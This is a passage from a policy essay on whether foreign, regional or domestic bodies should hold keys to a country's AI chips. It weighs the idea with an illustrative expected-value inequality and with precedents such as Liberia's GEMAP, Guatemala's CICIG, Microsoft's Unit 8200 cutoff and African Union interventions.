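
Nancy Birdsall, a development economist otherwise sympathetic to Collier, wrote in Boston Review that she had less confidence in military guarantees from a distance than in more ordinary measures with stronger evidence behind them. Miguel, another economist in the debate, questioned the premise, pointing out that African growth had improved since about 2000. He also doubted that outsiders could or should provide the public goods that states normally provide.

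Collier answered the charge of colonialism in the same Boston Review forum. He wrote that colonialism meant undemocratic empires conquering territory and running it for their own elites. International peacekeeping, he said, was temporary, had the approval of democratic governments, and aimed to leave behind governments that answered to their citizens. This defends peacekeeping better than it defends his plan for coups, which the reply does not mention. His definition is also too narrow, since Britain and France kept large empires while they were democracies at home. A foreign key would fail his test of being temporary if the manufacturer had built it permanently into the chips.

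A foreign-held key avoids McGovern's main objection, because refusing a licence does not install a military ruler. But the double standard remains, because under most of the designs described earlier, the US government would have a say over data centres in Nairobi while Kenya would have none over data centres in Virginia.

Outsiders have since shown more interest in the protection Collier proposed than in the condition he attached to it. Journal of Democracy's *How the United States Is Raising the Risk of African Coups* (2026) reports that juntas have toppled elected governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, and describes a coup attempt by special forces in Benin in December 2025. Nigeria helped defeat that attempt with air strikes but did not publicly tie its help to fair elections. The page introduces an essay in which Calin Trenkov-Wermuth and Alexander Noyes argue that US counterterrorism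 strategy in West Africa is making coups more likely.

### Mazrui's African trustees

The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui thought the main problem with trusteeship was who the trustees were. In August 1994, weeks after the genocide in Rwanda, he proposed in a newspaper article on "recolonization" that collapsed African states be put under temporary outside administration. His model was the UN's role in the Congo in the early 1960s, but he wanted African and Asian countries among the trustees. Under his plan, five large African states would form an African security council. He later argued that a Pan-African emergency force should answer to African institutions, because Western powers controlled the UN Security Council. He used the term "self-colonisation" for intervention by Africans that was mainly for the good of the people concerned.

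The word infuriated many African scholars. The South African anthropologist Archie Mafeje replied that benign colonisation was a contradiction in terms, because colonisation means imposing rule on people, whoever does it. He thought Africans resented regional powers such as Nigeria and South Africa and would not welcome them as guardians. He also pointed out that the Congo's first prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, was killed while the UN was supposedly looking after the country.

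In his rejoinder, reprinted as Mazrui (2008), Mazrui answers with the case of Uganda. In 1979 the army of Tanzania, a poor neighbour, marched to Kampala and drove out the dictator Idi Amin. That shows African states can remove a tyrant, but it does not answer Mafeje's point about imposition. Mazrui later wrote that Tanzania had left too soon and tried too hard to restore the previous president, Milton Obote, with terrible results.

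In 1997 Mazrui counted the overthrow of Zaire's dictator Mobutu, with help from Rwanda and Uganda, as another success, though he cautioned that the long-term outcome was unclear. The next year Rwanda and Uganda went to war against the man they had helped install. Adem (2026), in *Mazrui's Pan-Africanism*, still thinks that many elements of Mazrui's thought have held up. The idea that Africans should do the intervening has lasted better than the word "recolonization".

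Choosing neighbouring countries as keyholders would answer part of the charge of colonialism, but it would not clearly make the keyholders less selfish. Tanzania and Uganda would know more than Canada about what Kenya's police were doing, and they would have more reason to care because refugees would cross into their territory. But neighbours also have border disputes, competing ports and preferred candidates in each other's elections.

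### What a key needs in order to protect anyone

A keyholder first has to find out what the computers are doing. A data centre that transcribes court hearings looks much the same from outside as one that transcribes tapped phone calls. The keyholder could demand detailed records, but a foreign government would then be able to read Kenyans' data in the name of protecting them. It could instead rely on journalists and defectors, who are scarcest in the countries with the worst governments. Collier's plan was easier in this respect because elections take place in public on a known date, while governments start reading their opponents' messages in secret.

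The keyholder also has to be willing to act. Collier liked his plan partly because withdrawing protection from a government "requires … inaction", and a chip that needs regular licences has the same advantage. Outsiders have tolerated some dictators mainly because soldiers are expensive and sometimes die, and a key would make them much more willing to act in those cases. It would change very little where they tolerated dictators who supplied oil or military bases. Refusing a licence would also still be a political act, because everyone would know who had shut down the computers.

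The keyholder then has to stop the abuse without cutting off hospitals and banks. Governments often run many services on the same cloud, and a ruler who expected a cut-off could put the secret police's systems on the same machines as the health service's. Letting chips keep running pre-approved models, as described earlier, would solve this for a model with a single medical use. It would help less with a general language model, which can both answer patients' questions and sort intercepted messages.

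Finally, the ruler must have no other source of compute. He might have smuggled chips, older chips without locks, or an account with a Chinese cloud company. He can download a free model, and many drones and cameras carry small processors of their own, which licences for data-centre chips would not cover. A key would therefore protect citizens best if its holders controlled nearly all the compute a country could get, which is the situation critics of digital colonialism object to most strongly.

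### The comparison as an inequality

Judged only by its expected results, a foreign key helps citizens if

a·e·H > w·L

Here *a* is the chance that the government would turn AI against its people if there were no key, and *e* is the chance that the key would stop it or deter it from trying. *H* is the harm averted, minus any damage the cut-off does to hospitals and other services. *w* is the chance that the keyholder uses the key for its own ends, and *L* is the resulting loss to the citizens. *a* and *w* cover the same period, say 20 years.

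The numbers in this example are invented and show only how the comparison works. Suppose *a* is 0.2, *H* is 100 units of harm, *w* is 0.3, and *L* is 10 units. There is also an 80 percent chance that the keyholder learns about the abuse in time, a 50 percent chance that it acts if it learns in time, and a 75 percent chance that the ruler then has no substitute. Multiplying these three probabilities gives an *e* of 0.3.

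| Invented case | Protection (a·e·H) | Misuse (w·L) | Does the key help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | Yes |
| Keyholder's chance of acting falls from 50 to 20 percent | 0.2 × 0.12 × 100 = 2.4 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | No |
| Misuse does two and a half times as much damage | 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | No |

Because *e* is lower than any of the three probabilities it combines, a keyholder that is fairly good at everything may still fail most of the time.

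Requiring two foreign governments to refuse would reduce both protection and misuse. If they decided independently, each with the same chances as the single keyholder above, protection would fall from 6 to 3 and misuse from 3 to 0.9. Misuse would fall by a larger proportion, but the citizens' net gain would drop from 3 units to 2.1. Governments would probably agree more readily about a massacre than about a trade dispute, which would improve the two-key result.

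Defenders of foreign keys mostly argue about *a* and *H*. Past dictators lost power as they grew old, quarrelled with their generals or ran out of money to pay the police. If AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely, *H* might be enormous, and even a small chance of preventing that would outweigh a lot of minor misuse. But this reasoning applies to every country, and it would justify foreign keys over American and British data centres at least as strongly, since the most capable AI is in the United States.

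*AI-Enabled Coups* treats established democracies as vulnerable too, so the risk of a coup also raises *L*, the other side of the inequality. If a small group seized power in a country that held keys to other countries' chips, it would also get those keys, and Kenyans could lose their compute to a foreign dictator. *L* therefore has to include rare disasters as well as ordinary trade disputes.

Critics mostly dispute *e*, *w* and *L*, and they have good historical reason to put *w* fairly high. Krasner cites John Owen's count of 198 forcible interventions to change other countries' domestic regimes between 1555 and 2000. The interveners' main motive was their own security. Krasner's account of the Balkans is more mixed. From 1832, when Greece became independent, the European powers recognised new states there only if they promised to respect minority rights. Some people in Western Europe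 cared about the minorities, but the governments mainly feared that ethnic conflict would draw them into wars.

A selfish motive does not always hurt the people concerned. Balkan minorities, for example, could benefit from rights that foreigners demanded for strategic reasons. Owen's count also covers armies, and a key is much easier to use than an army. That ease could make a keyholder more willing to stop a massacre, but it also makes petty misuse more tempting. The cut-offs described earlier provide little evidence about *e*, because those controls were not set up to restrain local rulers, but they show that governments do use such power for their own ends.

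### Why domination does not fit in the sum

If a keyholder were so trustworthy that *w* was zero, the right-hand side would be zero, and a key with any chance of preventing abuse would pass the test. Pettit's objection would remain, because it does not depend on how likely the keyholder is to interfere.

Some effects of domination do belong in the sum. If ministers drop a good policy for fear of losing their licences, *L* should include that loss. One could also add a fixed penalty for living under someone else's power. But someone would have to decide how large that penalty was and whether a 20 percent chance of tyranny justified accepting it, and the objection is largely about who gets to decide. A surgeon may correctly calculate that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to operate without the patient's consent.

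Defenders of foreign keyholders can fairly reply that the citizens may never have consented to their ruler either. Collier writes that countries such as Burundi have "presidential sovereignty" more than national sovereignty, and a president with an obedient AI police force would dominate his people too. Removing the foreign key would then leave them under one unaccountable power instead of two. But this reply supports asking the citizens, where that is possible, whether they want a foreign key. Even if the benefits to Kenyans outweighed the harms, that would give them a reason to accept a key but would not entitle anyone to impose one on them.

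## What happened when outsiders held a veto inside a state

Nobody has yet used foreign control over AI chips to protect people from their own government, so the evidence has to come from other powers that outsiders have held inside states. In Liberia, foreign accountants could refuse to sign the government's cheques. In Guatemala, a commission backed by the United Nations investigated presidents. Technology companies have occasionally cut off a government that misused their products, but they have more often obeyed governments.

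### Liberia's second signature

Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, and an unelected transitional government ran the country until the elections of late 2005. Some of its officials stole a great deal. Lyons (2005), in *GEMAP*, mentions reports that a secret mining deal was awarded without bids, and that $2 million in wages owed to civil servants was spent on cars for politicians.

Foreign donors, who were paying for much of the reconstruction, wanted to put foreign experts in Liberia's ministries and foreign judges in its courts, and to have the UN Security Council make the plan compulsory. The transitional government refused, but on 9 September 2005, a month before the elections, it signed a version without the judges, called the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). According to Gilpin and Hsu, in *Is Liberia's Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program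 a "Necessary Intrusion"?*, it signed after major donors threatened to withdraw all support. Opponents argued that a caretaker government had no authority to bind an elected one. The foreign parties included Ghana, Nigeria and the African Union as well as the United States and the World Bank, so this was partly the African oversight that Mazrui wanted, although most of the money that donors threatened to withdraw came from outside Africa.

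Payments at the main port, the international airport, the forestry authority and several other agencies now needed signatures from both a Liberian manager and a foreign financial controller. The controller could block a payment but could not make one alone. A committee chaired by Liberia's head of state, with the US ambassador as deputy, oversaw the programme and helped settle disputes.

According to *Final Evaluation of USAID GEMAP Activities* (Cohen, Mohan and colleagues, 2010), the controllers refused to sign for anything that lacked a proper voucher or was not in the budget. They also stopped agencies from paying staff in cash, which made it harder to collect wages for workers who did not exist. The controllers thought the rules and manuals they wrote mattered more than their signatures, but managers would not have followed the manuals if the controllers had been unable to refuse payment.

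The evaluation reports large financial gains, but most of them had only a loose connection with the veto:

| Result | Change | Connection with co-signing |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | Up 37 percent in 2006 | Weak: a new system of paying through banks, among other measures |
| Tax revenue | $139.8 million in 2007, $190 million in 2009 | Uncertain: new customs and payment systems, and a growing economy |
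| Forestry revenue | $551,000 in 2008/09, on course for $12 million the next year | Indirect: new concessions under rules that a controller helped to write |
| Government fuel | About $9.5 million saved in 2008/09 | Weak: an adviser helped an agency track how officials used fuel |

Liberia could have introduced the bank payments without giving any foreigner a veto. The country was also recovering from a war and had a new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who wanted to reform its finances. Her finance minister, Antoinette Sayeh, said in 2008 that it was difficult to separate the programme's effects from those of the government's own reforms. USAID, the American aid agency that had funded the work, commissioned the evaluation, which is more convincing on what the controllers did day to day than on how much money they saved.

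I have found no good poll of Liberians' views on the plan, but they debated it in public. *Weighing the Liberia Economic Governance Action Plan*, a commentary in the online Liberian magazine The Perspective, said the draft reminded many people of the nineteenth-century theory that whites had a duty to civilise blacks. Another commentary, *Crying Trusteeship & Sovereignty To Maintain Recklessness And Fiscal Mismanagement*, replied that officials were complaining about sovereignty while signing away the next government's revenue in bogus contracts. Cohen and colleagues found that the public still knew about the programme only vaguely, and that many citizens worried about losing sovereignty.

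President Sirleaf called the programme a "necessary intrusion" and said her government should make it unnecessary within a reasonable time. People inside and outside the government told the evaluators that her support was central to the programme's success. Managers who disliked a controller sometimes got him replaced, but more often she backed the controller or moved the manager. In some cases both lost their jobs. For political reasons, she was occasionally unwilling to step in, and a controller without her support could do much less.

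The controllers also needed oversight. One went to South Africa for software training and took a potential local dealer in the software with him, which looked like a conflict of interest. He left Liberia before his contract ended rather than face possible charges. The evaluators thought the American contractor that employed him should have dismissed him or made sure he stood trial.

The foreign controllers handed their signing powers to Liberians in September and October 2009. Six months later the evaluators found the procedures still in place. But between 2010 and 2012 the forestry authority, where a foreign controller had worked until the handover, issued irregular logging permits covering nearly a quarter of the country. Ciorciari's 2021 book comparing such arrangements, *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, concludes that GEMAP provided important benefits under Sirleaf but that its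 reforms were hard to sustain when commitment at home weakened.

GEMAP is the closest of these cases to a shared key, but its foreign controllers could see what each payment was for and refuse one invoice while approving the next. Someone who licenses chips would usually know much less about how the chips were being used, and a refusal could stop a whole data centre. GEMAP also protected Liberians mainly from theft by officials whom the president herself wanted to control, so it is weak evidence that a foreign signature would restrain an abusive president.

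### Guatemala's commission against impunity

Guatemala is that harder test because its foreign investigators pursued two sitting presidents. Criminal networks had grown out of military intelligence during the civil war of 1960 to 1996 and kept their connections in the state. Murders rose from 24 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 43.6 in 2006, and about 93 percent went unsolved, according to International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018). The networks were targeting some members of Guatemalan human rights groups, and these groups proposed an international body to investigate the networks.

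Guatemala's first agreement would have given foreigners full authority over their investigations and a share in prosecutions. The Constitutional Court rejected it because the constitution reserved the power to prosecute for the state. A revised agreement created the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) in 2007. The commission could investigate criminal networks and join a prosecution if invited, but Guatemalan prosecutors shared control and Guatemalan courts decided the cases (Matanock 2014, *Governance Delegation Agreements*). Congress approved the agreement and the government had to renew it every two years, so Guatemala's consent was much better than the consent Liberia's transitional government could give.

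In April 2015 the commission and the attorney general's office exposed a scheme in which importers bribed officials to avoid customs duties. Investigators accused President Otto Pérez Molina of helping to run it. Guatemalans protested for months, Congress voted to remove his immunity, and he resigned in September. A judge sent him to jail to await trial. A Guatemalan court convicted him in December 2022, more than three years after the commission had left.

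The commission gave Guatemalan prosecutors evidence and protection they had lacked, but it could not have removed Pérez Molina on its own. International Crisis Group's 2016 report *Crutch to Catalyst* points out that the commission could not function without those prosecutors, and credits two attorneys general, Claudia Paz y Paz and Thelma Aldana, with the courage to pursue powerful people. The protesters also mattered, because members of Congress had been reluctant to act against the president until inaction became dangerous for them.

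Over 12 years the commission helped bring roughly 120 cases against 1,540 people, and BusinessDay reports more than 400 convictions. Matanock found that 7 of 11 cases in which the commission was co-prosecutor had ended in conviction by early 2011, while the national conviction rate for murder was around 1 or 2 percent. Eleven cases is a very small sample, and ordinary prosecutors could hardly have matched the commission, which had a budget of about $20 million a year. But it deliberately chose cases that were unlikely to succeed without it, which makes the result more impressive.

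The commission's effect on murder is disputed. International Crisis Group estimates that it prevented more than 4,500 murders between 2007 and 2017. The group compared Guatemala with a weighted combination of similar countries and found that Guatemala's murder rate fell by an average of 5 percent a year while theirs rose by 1 percent. Matanock, whose figures stop in 2011, saw no clear break in the trend after the commission arrived. The later data favour International Crisis Group's view, but the explanation is still uncertain. If the commission saved lives by getting more murders solved, killings should have risen when fewer were solved. Impunity for murder had returned to 94.2 percent in 2018, yet the murder rate fell by another 13 percent in the first seven months of that year. Perhaps the effect takes time to wear off, or other policies caused part of the decline.

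In its final year, the commission had the support of 70 percent of Guatemalans, according to International Crisis Group's *Curtain Falls on Guatemala's International Commission against Impunity* (2019). A survey experiment in *Untouchable Forces* (2020) found that naming the commission as the investigator made people more confident that the guilty would be caught and convicted. But it did little for their opinion of Guatemala's own security institutions, and it somewhat reduced the legitimacy of the state. When outsiders do a job well, citizens may become less willing to trust their own government with it.

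Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the presidency in 2015 partly because of public anger over the customs case. He supported the commission until it began investigating him, his brother and his son in 2017. A court later acquitted the brother and son. Morales declared the commission's Colombian head, Iván Velásquez, unwelcome in the country, but the Constitutional Court blocked the expulsion. In August 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate, while armoured jeeps donated by the United States drove past its offices. A few days later the authorities refused to let Velásquez back into Guatemala. The Constitutional Court overruled that decision too, but Velásquez never returned to his post, and the commission closed in September 2019.

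The United States had been its largest donor, giving nearly $45 million. When Morales announced that the mandate would end, the other donors issued a statement of regret, which the United States did not sign. Morales had moved Guatemala's embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, as the Trump administration had done, and later accepted an agreement on asylum seekers that Washington wanted. International Crisis Group concludes that the administration was willing to give up the fight against corruption in return for other goals.

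After the commission left, the attorney general dismissed the head of the special prosecutor's office it had helped establish. The dismissed prosecutor fled the country, as did dozens of other prosecutors and judges. But in 2023, voters elected Bernardo Arévalo, who had campaigned against corruption, and he took office despite prosecutors' attempts to stop him.

Morales could not have disabled a key held in another country by barring one man from entering, a point that defenders of foreign keys might cite in their favor. But he also benefited from Washington's loss of interest, and a keyholder there could lose interest in the same way. The commission also had a different kind of power from a veto over compute, which only stops machines and would not have put Pérez Molina on trial. The commission gathered evidence for local courts, which heard both sides before punishing anyone.

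### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The closest thing so far to a protective veto over compute came from a company, Microsoft. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

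Microsoft shut off particular services and left others running, including those that protect Israel from cyberattacks. This shutoff was far more precise than the company's suspension of Nayara two months earlier. The case suggests that a cloud company can stop some kinds of abuse without cutting off a country's hospitals, at least when the customer keeps the work in separate accounts.

But Microsoft withdrew its support late, and this probably did not end the surveillance, because the unit could use another provider. In May the company had said it had found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. It does not normally look at customers' data, so it relied on journalists and their sources to learn what the unit was storing. Some of its employees had been protesting against its military contracts for more than a year, and it had dismissed several of them. The Guardian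 reported that the unit moved the data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision had not damaged the army's capabilities.

A key built into the chips would be harder to escape, because switching cloud companies would not help if the new company's chips needed the same licence. The keyholder would still have to separate the surveillance work from everything else on the machines, which Microsoft could do because it ran the accounts. The Palestinians at risk from this surveillance in the West Bank and Gaza were not Israeli citizens. They cannot vote in Israel's national elections, and they had no say over Microsoft's contract or its withdrawal.

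### Satellite internet in Iran and Uganda

An outsider can also protect people by keeping a service on. On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off nearly all access to the internet. Iranians with smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite service of the American company SpaceX, could still send videos abroad, and SpaceX reportedly stopped charging them. Most estimates put the number of terminals in the tens of thousands, in a country of about 90 million people. The government jammed the signals and searched for the dishes. Starlink helped people document the repression but did not prevent it, and more than 3,000 people died by the government's own count.

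A week earlier SpaceX had made the opposite decision in Uganda. It disabled Starlink terminals throughout the country on 1 January, two weeks before a presidential election, after the communications regulator objected that it had no licence. Starlink had no licence in Iran either, and a board of the UN's telecommunications agency had already sided with Iran in a complaint about this, so the legal position does not explain the difference well. SpaceX hoped to do business in Uganda, but had little business to lose in Iran because of American sanctions and Iran's hostility. The US government had also encouraged companies to help Iranians get online. SpaceX probably acted on these interests, though it may also have thought Iranians were in greater danger.

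Satellite internet is almost the reverse of a veto over compute, because the foreign company helps citizens by refusing to switch the service off. This gives some support to foreign ownership of services that a ruler would like to close, but not to an off-switch, which in Uganda worked in the government's favour.

### Mobile operators that obeyed

Two days before Uganda's election, the regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public access to the internet, exempting some essential systems, such as those of hospitals and banks. The operators complied, including the two largest, MTN and Airtel, which belong to South African and Indian groups. Having foreign owners, in this case from the Global South, did not protect Ugandans from the shutdown. President Yoweri Museveni, who had ruled since 1986, officially won about 72 percent of the vote.

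Foreign telecom operators have masts, licences and employees in the country, which makes it hard for them to refuse government orders. Vodafone, a British company, suspended its service in Egypt during the 2011 uprising, saying Egyptian law required it to. In Myanmar, the Norwegian company Telenor obeyed orders to block the internet after the 2021 coup. It later decided to leave, saying the army wanted it to activate equipment for intercepting calls. But it sold the business, with about 18 million customers, to a group whose local partner had links to the army. Leaving reduced Telenor's own complicity but may have made its customers worse off.

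In Zimbabwe, a local court restored internet access. The government shut down the internet in January 2019 during protests over fuel prices, and Econet, the largest operator, complied. Human rights lawyers and a media freedom group went to the High Court, which ruled that the minister who gave the order had no legal power to do so. Because the ruling concerned only that minister's authority, it did not establish that all shutdowns were illegal, but Zimbabweans still got more help from their own lawyers than from any foreign supplier.

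These companies controlled networks inside the country, where soldiers could come to their offices. A keyholder abroad would be safer from that kind of pressure, but if it wanted to sell anything to that country's government, it would still face commercial pressure, as SpaceX did.

### Huawei in Uganda and Zambia

A supplier's staff may also help the ruler. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei employees had helped intelligence officers in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. In Uganda, according to the newspaper, the employees helped officers get into the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition politician, and the police then stopped a rally he had planned and arrested him and dozens of supporters. In Zambia, they reportedly helped locate bloggers who ran an opposition news site.

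Huawei rejected the allegations as unfounded and inaccurate and said its rules forbid employees to compromise customers' data or privacy. Both governments also denied the reports. The newspaper found no evidence that China's government had ordered the spying or that Huawei's executives in China knew about it. If the account is right, a few engineers may simply have been trying to please an important customer.

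Selling and maintaining a network differs from holding a veto over it, but a keyholder that monitored chips for signs of abuse would also have employees with access to sensitive information, whom a government could ask for help. The rules for a key would need to cover when its holder may refuse a licence and what it may tell the host government.

### What protection depended on

The interests of the outsiders who held the veto explain more of these outcomes than anything else. Donors to Liberia wanted officials to stop stealing, partly because it was the donors' money, and most Liberians wanted the same. In 2009 Liberia received $408 million in aid, more than its government's total revenue. The European controllers of Egypt's finances also supervised spending, but they were there to collect debts. In Guatemala, American support lasted until the US government wanted something else from Morales.

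Local partners mattered nearly as much. This is a problem for the protective claim, since the worst rulers are the least likely to cooperate. But the partner need not be the ruler. In Guatemala, independent prosecutors, judges and protesters were enough for several years, despite opposition from two presidents. A foreign key may therefore be most useful in countries where some institutions still resist the ruler and could tell the keyholder what the ruler is doing. In a country such as Iran, where the ruler controls the courts and the police, an outsider has few people to work with.

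Public consent made the outsiders' work more legitimate and probably more effective, but it did not keep them in place. Guatemala's commission had 70 percent public support and still had to close, while Liberia's less well-known programme handed over its powers largely as planned. The commission might have survived under a treaty that let citizens, and not only the president, decide whether to renew it.

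Researchers disagree about whether a narrow mandate helps. Matanock argues that outsiders achieve more when they have full authority and do not have to coordinate with a weak state. Her main example is the Australian-led mission to the Solomon Islands in 2003, which the government requested after militias had made the country almost ungovernable. The mission had more than 2,000 people and authority above that of local officials, and she credits it with restoring the rule of law. Papua New Guinea, which had a stronger state, agreed only to share authority with Australians, and the results were much more modest.

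More authority does not guarantee success, though. U4's *Comparing peer based anti corruption missions in Kosovo and Guatemala* (2019) notes that the European Union's mission in Kosovo could try its own cases and annul decisions by local prosecutors and judges, powers that Guatemala never gave the mission there. Yet the EU's own auditors concluded in 2012 that its rule-of-law assistance to Kosovo was not effective enough. For compute, I think the narrower power is safer, because wrongly refusing to sign one invoice does far less damage than wrongly ordering a shutdown.

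Matanock's comparison also raises a problem about consent. Stronger states give outsiders less authority, so the governments that agree to the most intrusive arrangements tend to be those least able to refuse. In the Solomon Islands, at least, a majority in parliament could end the mission.

### How much a few cases can show

These cases cannot support a general rule about foreign vetoes. Ciorciari counts nine courts that mixed foreign and local judges, several police missions, a handful of anti-corruption commissions and a few financial programmes since the end of the Cold War. He studied the most prominent and best-funded ones, reasoning that if these struggled, others would probably do worse. That approach is sensible for learning what goes wrong but less useful for estimating how often. Governments also had to agree to most of these arrangements, so the sample leaves out rulers who would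 never have signed.

The UN Security Council imposed a court to try the killers of former Lebanese prime minister Rafiq Hariri after Lebanon's politicians could not agree on one. Ciorciari writes that the court could not apprehend its suspects because it lacked strong domestic cooperation. A foreign keyholder could avoid that failure because it would not need local police to stop a chip, but it would still need help to find out which chips to stop.

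The technology cases come mostly from journalists, who are more likely to notice a dramatic shutdown than a quiet refusal to sell. They also cannot easily report on a ruler who decided not to build a surveillance system because he feared losing his supplier. If such deterrence is common, these cases make foreign keys look less useful than they are. But that fear is reasonable only if the supplier is willing to act, and most of the companies described here gave rulers little reason to think they would.

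## Arrangements that try to meet both concerns

Critics of a foreign-held key to a country's AI data centres object to who would hold it, while its defenders mainly want to keep it out of the ruler's reach. Neighbouring states or the country's own courts could hold the key instead, or rich and poor countries could hold keys to each other's data centres. A treaty could also restrict what a foreign keyholder may do. Small AI models that run on local machines need no key, but a ruler can use them too.

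### Regional keyholders

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes regional authorities under the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the South American trade bloc Mercosur. These authorities would check each chip's signed report of what it has been doing (attestation), handle disputes and adapt the rules to local law, so that rich countries are not the only judges of who complies.

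If a data centre in Kampala stopped sending reports, its chips would lose some capabilities under Gomes's rules but would not shut down at once. Uganda would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring, and could then lose its certification. A serious or repeated violation would go to a global body, whose members might respond with export controls. That last step would bring the dispute back to the countries that make the chips.

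These rules would also do little for Ugandans who fear their own government. Gomes would start by requiring records of large training runs, regular check-ins, and controls on copying the most capable models. Police who used certified chips to match protesters' faces would break none of these rules. To protect the protesters, the AU would also need the power to refuse licences on grounds of repression.

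The AU's founding treaty already gives it a much more drastic power. Article 4(h) allows it to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Two thirds of the members, or 37 of 55, must agree, so 19 can block an intervention. The AU has never sent troops under this article, but it came close in Burundi.

In 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, ran for a third term, against the terms of the country's peace agreement. Protests, repression and a failed coup followed. In December at least 87 people died after an attack on army barracks, and the African Union's Peace and Security Council gave the government 96 hours to accept 5,000 peacekeepers. If it refused, the council would ask the African Union's heads of state to send them anyway. Burundi refused, and by the end of January the heads of state had dropped the idea.

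Wilén and Williams (2018), in *The African Union and coercive diplomacy*, attribute this partly to Burundi's diplomacy. Burundi had about 5,000 soldiers in the AU's mission in Somalia, and the AU could not easily do without them. Wilén and Williams also blame autocrats who did not want a precedent that others could use against them. Yahya Jammeh, The Gambia's dictator, was among the strongest opponents of the mission. In the same week, African governments re-elected Burundi to the council that had threatened it.

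*To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, an inside account from the World Peace Foundation, argues that leaders' wish to protect their regimes only partly explains the decision, because questions of substance and procedure also mattered. For example, troops were hard to find, and lawyers disagree about whether the AU can use force under Article 4(h) without the UN Security Council's approval, as Tladi explains in *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* (2022).

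Refusing a chip licence requires no troops and is not a use of force, so a regional keyholder would avoid most of these practical and legal problems. It would still need enough votes to act, and its members would have to decide in advance whether a deadlock left the chips on or off. If a decision took 37 votes, 19 governments could block it. Friendly governments could therefore keep any ruler's data centre running if the votes were needed to switch it off, while hostile ones could shut it down if the votes were needed to keep it on.

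Critics call regional organisations clubs of incumbents, because the presidents who vote in them may one day want leniency from each other. The AU's record gives this criticism considerable support. Wilén and Williams cite a finding that since 2003 the AU had suspended the country after 91 percent of coups and imposed sanctions after 73 percent. Coups threaten sitting presidents, but the AU had no rule on presidential term limits, which would constrain them. In May 2015, West African leaders dropped a proposal for a two-term limit after Togo and Jammeh's government in The Gambia objected.

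The main counterexample is Jammeh's own loss of power. In December 2016 he lost an election to Adama Barrow, conceded on television, and withdrew his concession a week later. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) threatened to enforce the result. Barrow took the oath on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and about 7,000 troops from Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal then entered The Gambia. Two days later, Jammeh agreed to leave.

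ECOWAS members had already accepted rules allowing military intervention when someone abruptly ends democracy in a member state, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Lessons from Gambia on Effective Regional Security Cooperation*. Gambians had also just voted, so outsiders had unusually clear evidence of what the population wanted. A regional key could work the same way, with members agreeing on the grounds for refusal before anyone knew which of them would be targeted first.

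But the circumstances were very favourable. Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017) points out that The Gambia had an army of at most about 1,000, that Senegal was its only land neighbour, and that nearby countries disliked Jammeh, who had supported rebels in Senegal. Few of those countries' presidents would have been open to the same criticism themselves. Hartmann (2017) also thinks the model is unlikely to spread to other parts of Africa.

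The intervention also enforced one election result without limiting the winner's power afterwards. Barrow did not keep a promise to limit presidential terms, according to allAfrica's *Gambia's Barrow Seeks Third Term As Voters Weigh Blackouts and High Prices* (2026). In December 2026 he won a third term with 39.3 percent of the vote, against 34.5 percent for his closest rival (allAfrica, *Gambia*, 2026).

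ECOWAS had much less success with the soldiers who seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, Nigeria cut off the electricity it sold there, about 70 percent of the country's supply. This is probably the closest precedent for a regional off-switch. Ordinary people lost electricity along with the army, and the junta stayed in power. In January 2024 the three military governments announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left a year later. ECOWAS eventually lifted its sanctions, and the political science site Good Authority concludes that they do not appear to have swayed the region's juntas.

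ECOWAS may also have lost its public support because of the sanctions. In surveys from 2019 to 2021, 73 percent of people in Burkina Faso and 65 percent in both Mali and Niger rated its influence positively, according to Afrobarometer (2024), an African survey network. Afrobarometer (2025) reported that Malians overwhelmingly rejected that influence in a more recent survey. People living under a junta may be careful about what they tell an interviewer, but many Malians had a real grievance because ECOWAS had closed their borders and frozen their state's assets.

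Mercosur and ASEAN would have different weaknesses as keyholders. Mercosur suspended Paraguay in 2012 after its congress removed the president in a hasty impeachment. The remaining members used Paraguay's absence to admit Venezuela, which Paraguay's senate had been blocking. A regional keyholder could misuse a protective power just as opportunistically. ASEAN normally decides by consensus and has a strong rule against interfering in members' affairs. After Myanmar's 2021 coup, it kept the junta's leader out of its summits, but Myanmar remained a member. ASEAN would probably be very reluctant to use a key against a member government, so the key would be of little use to that government's opponents.

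The AU would also need expertise it does not yet have. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured had done anything concrete on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that no country on the continent had an AI safety institute. The AU would also have to protect its key from larger powers. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the AU's Chinese-built headquarters had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the AU denied the report.

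### Domestic keyholders

Kenya could give the keys to its own institutions instead. Suppose the High Court, a parliamentary committee and the data protection commissioner each held one, and two of them had to sign before the police could run face recognition on a government cluster. The police would state their purpose when they applied and could appeal a refusal. Kenyans would be restraining their government through their own constitution, and no foreign official would need to see their data. But the American suppliers could still cut off the cluster for their own reasons.

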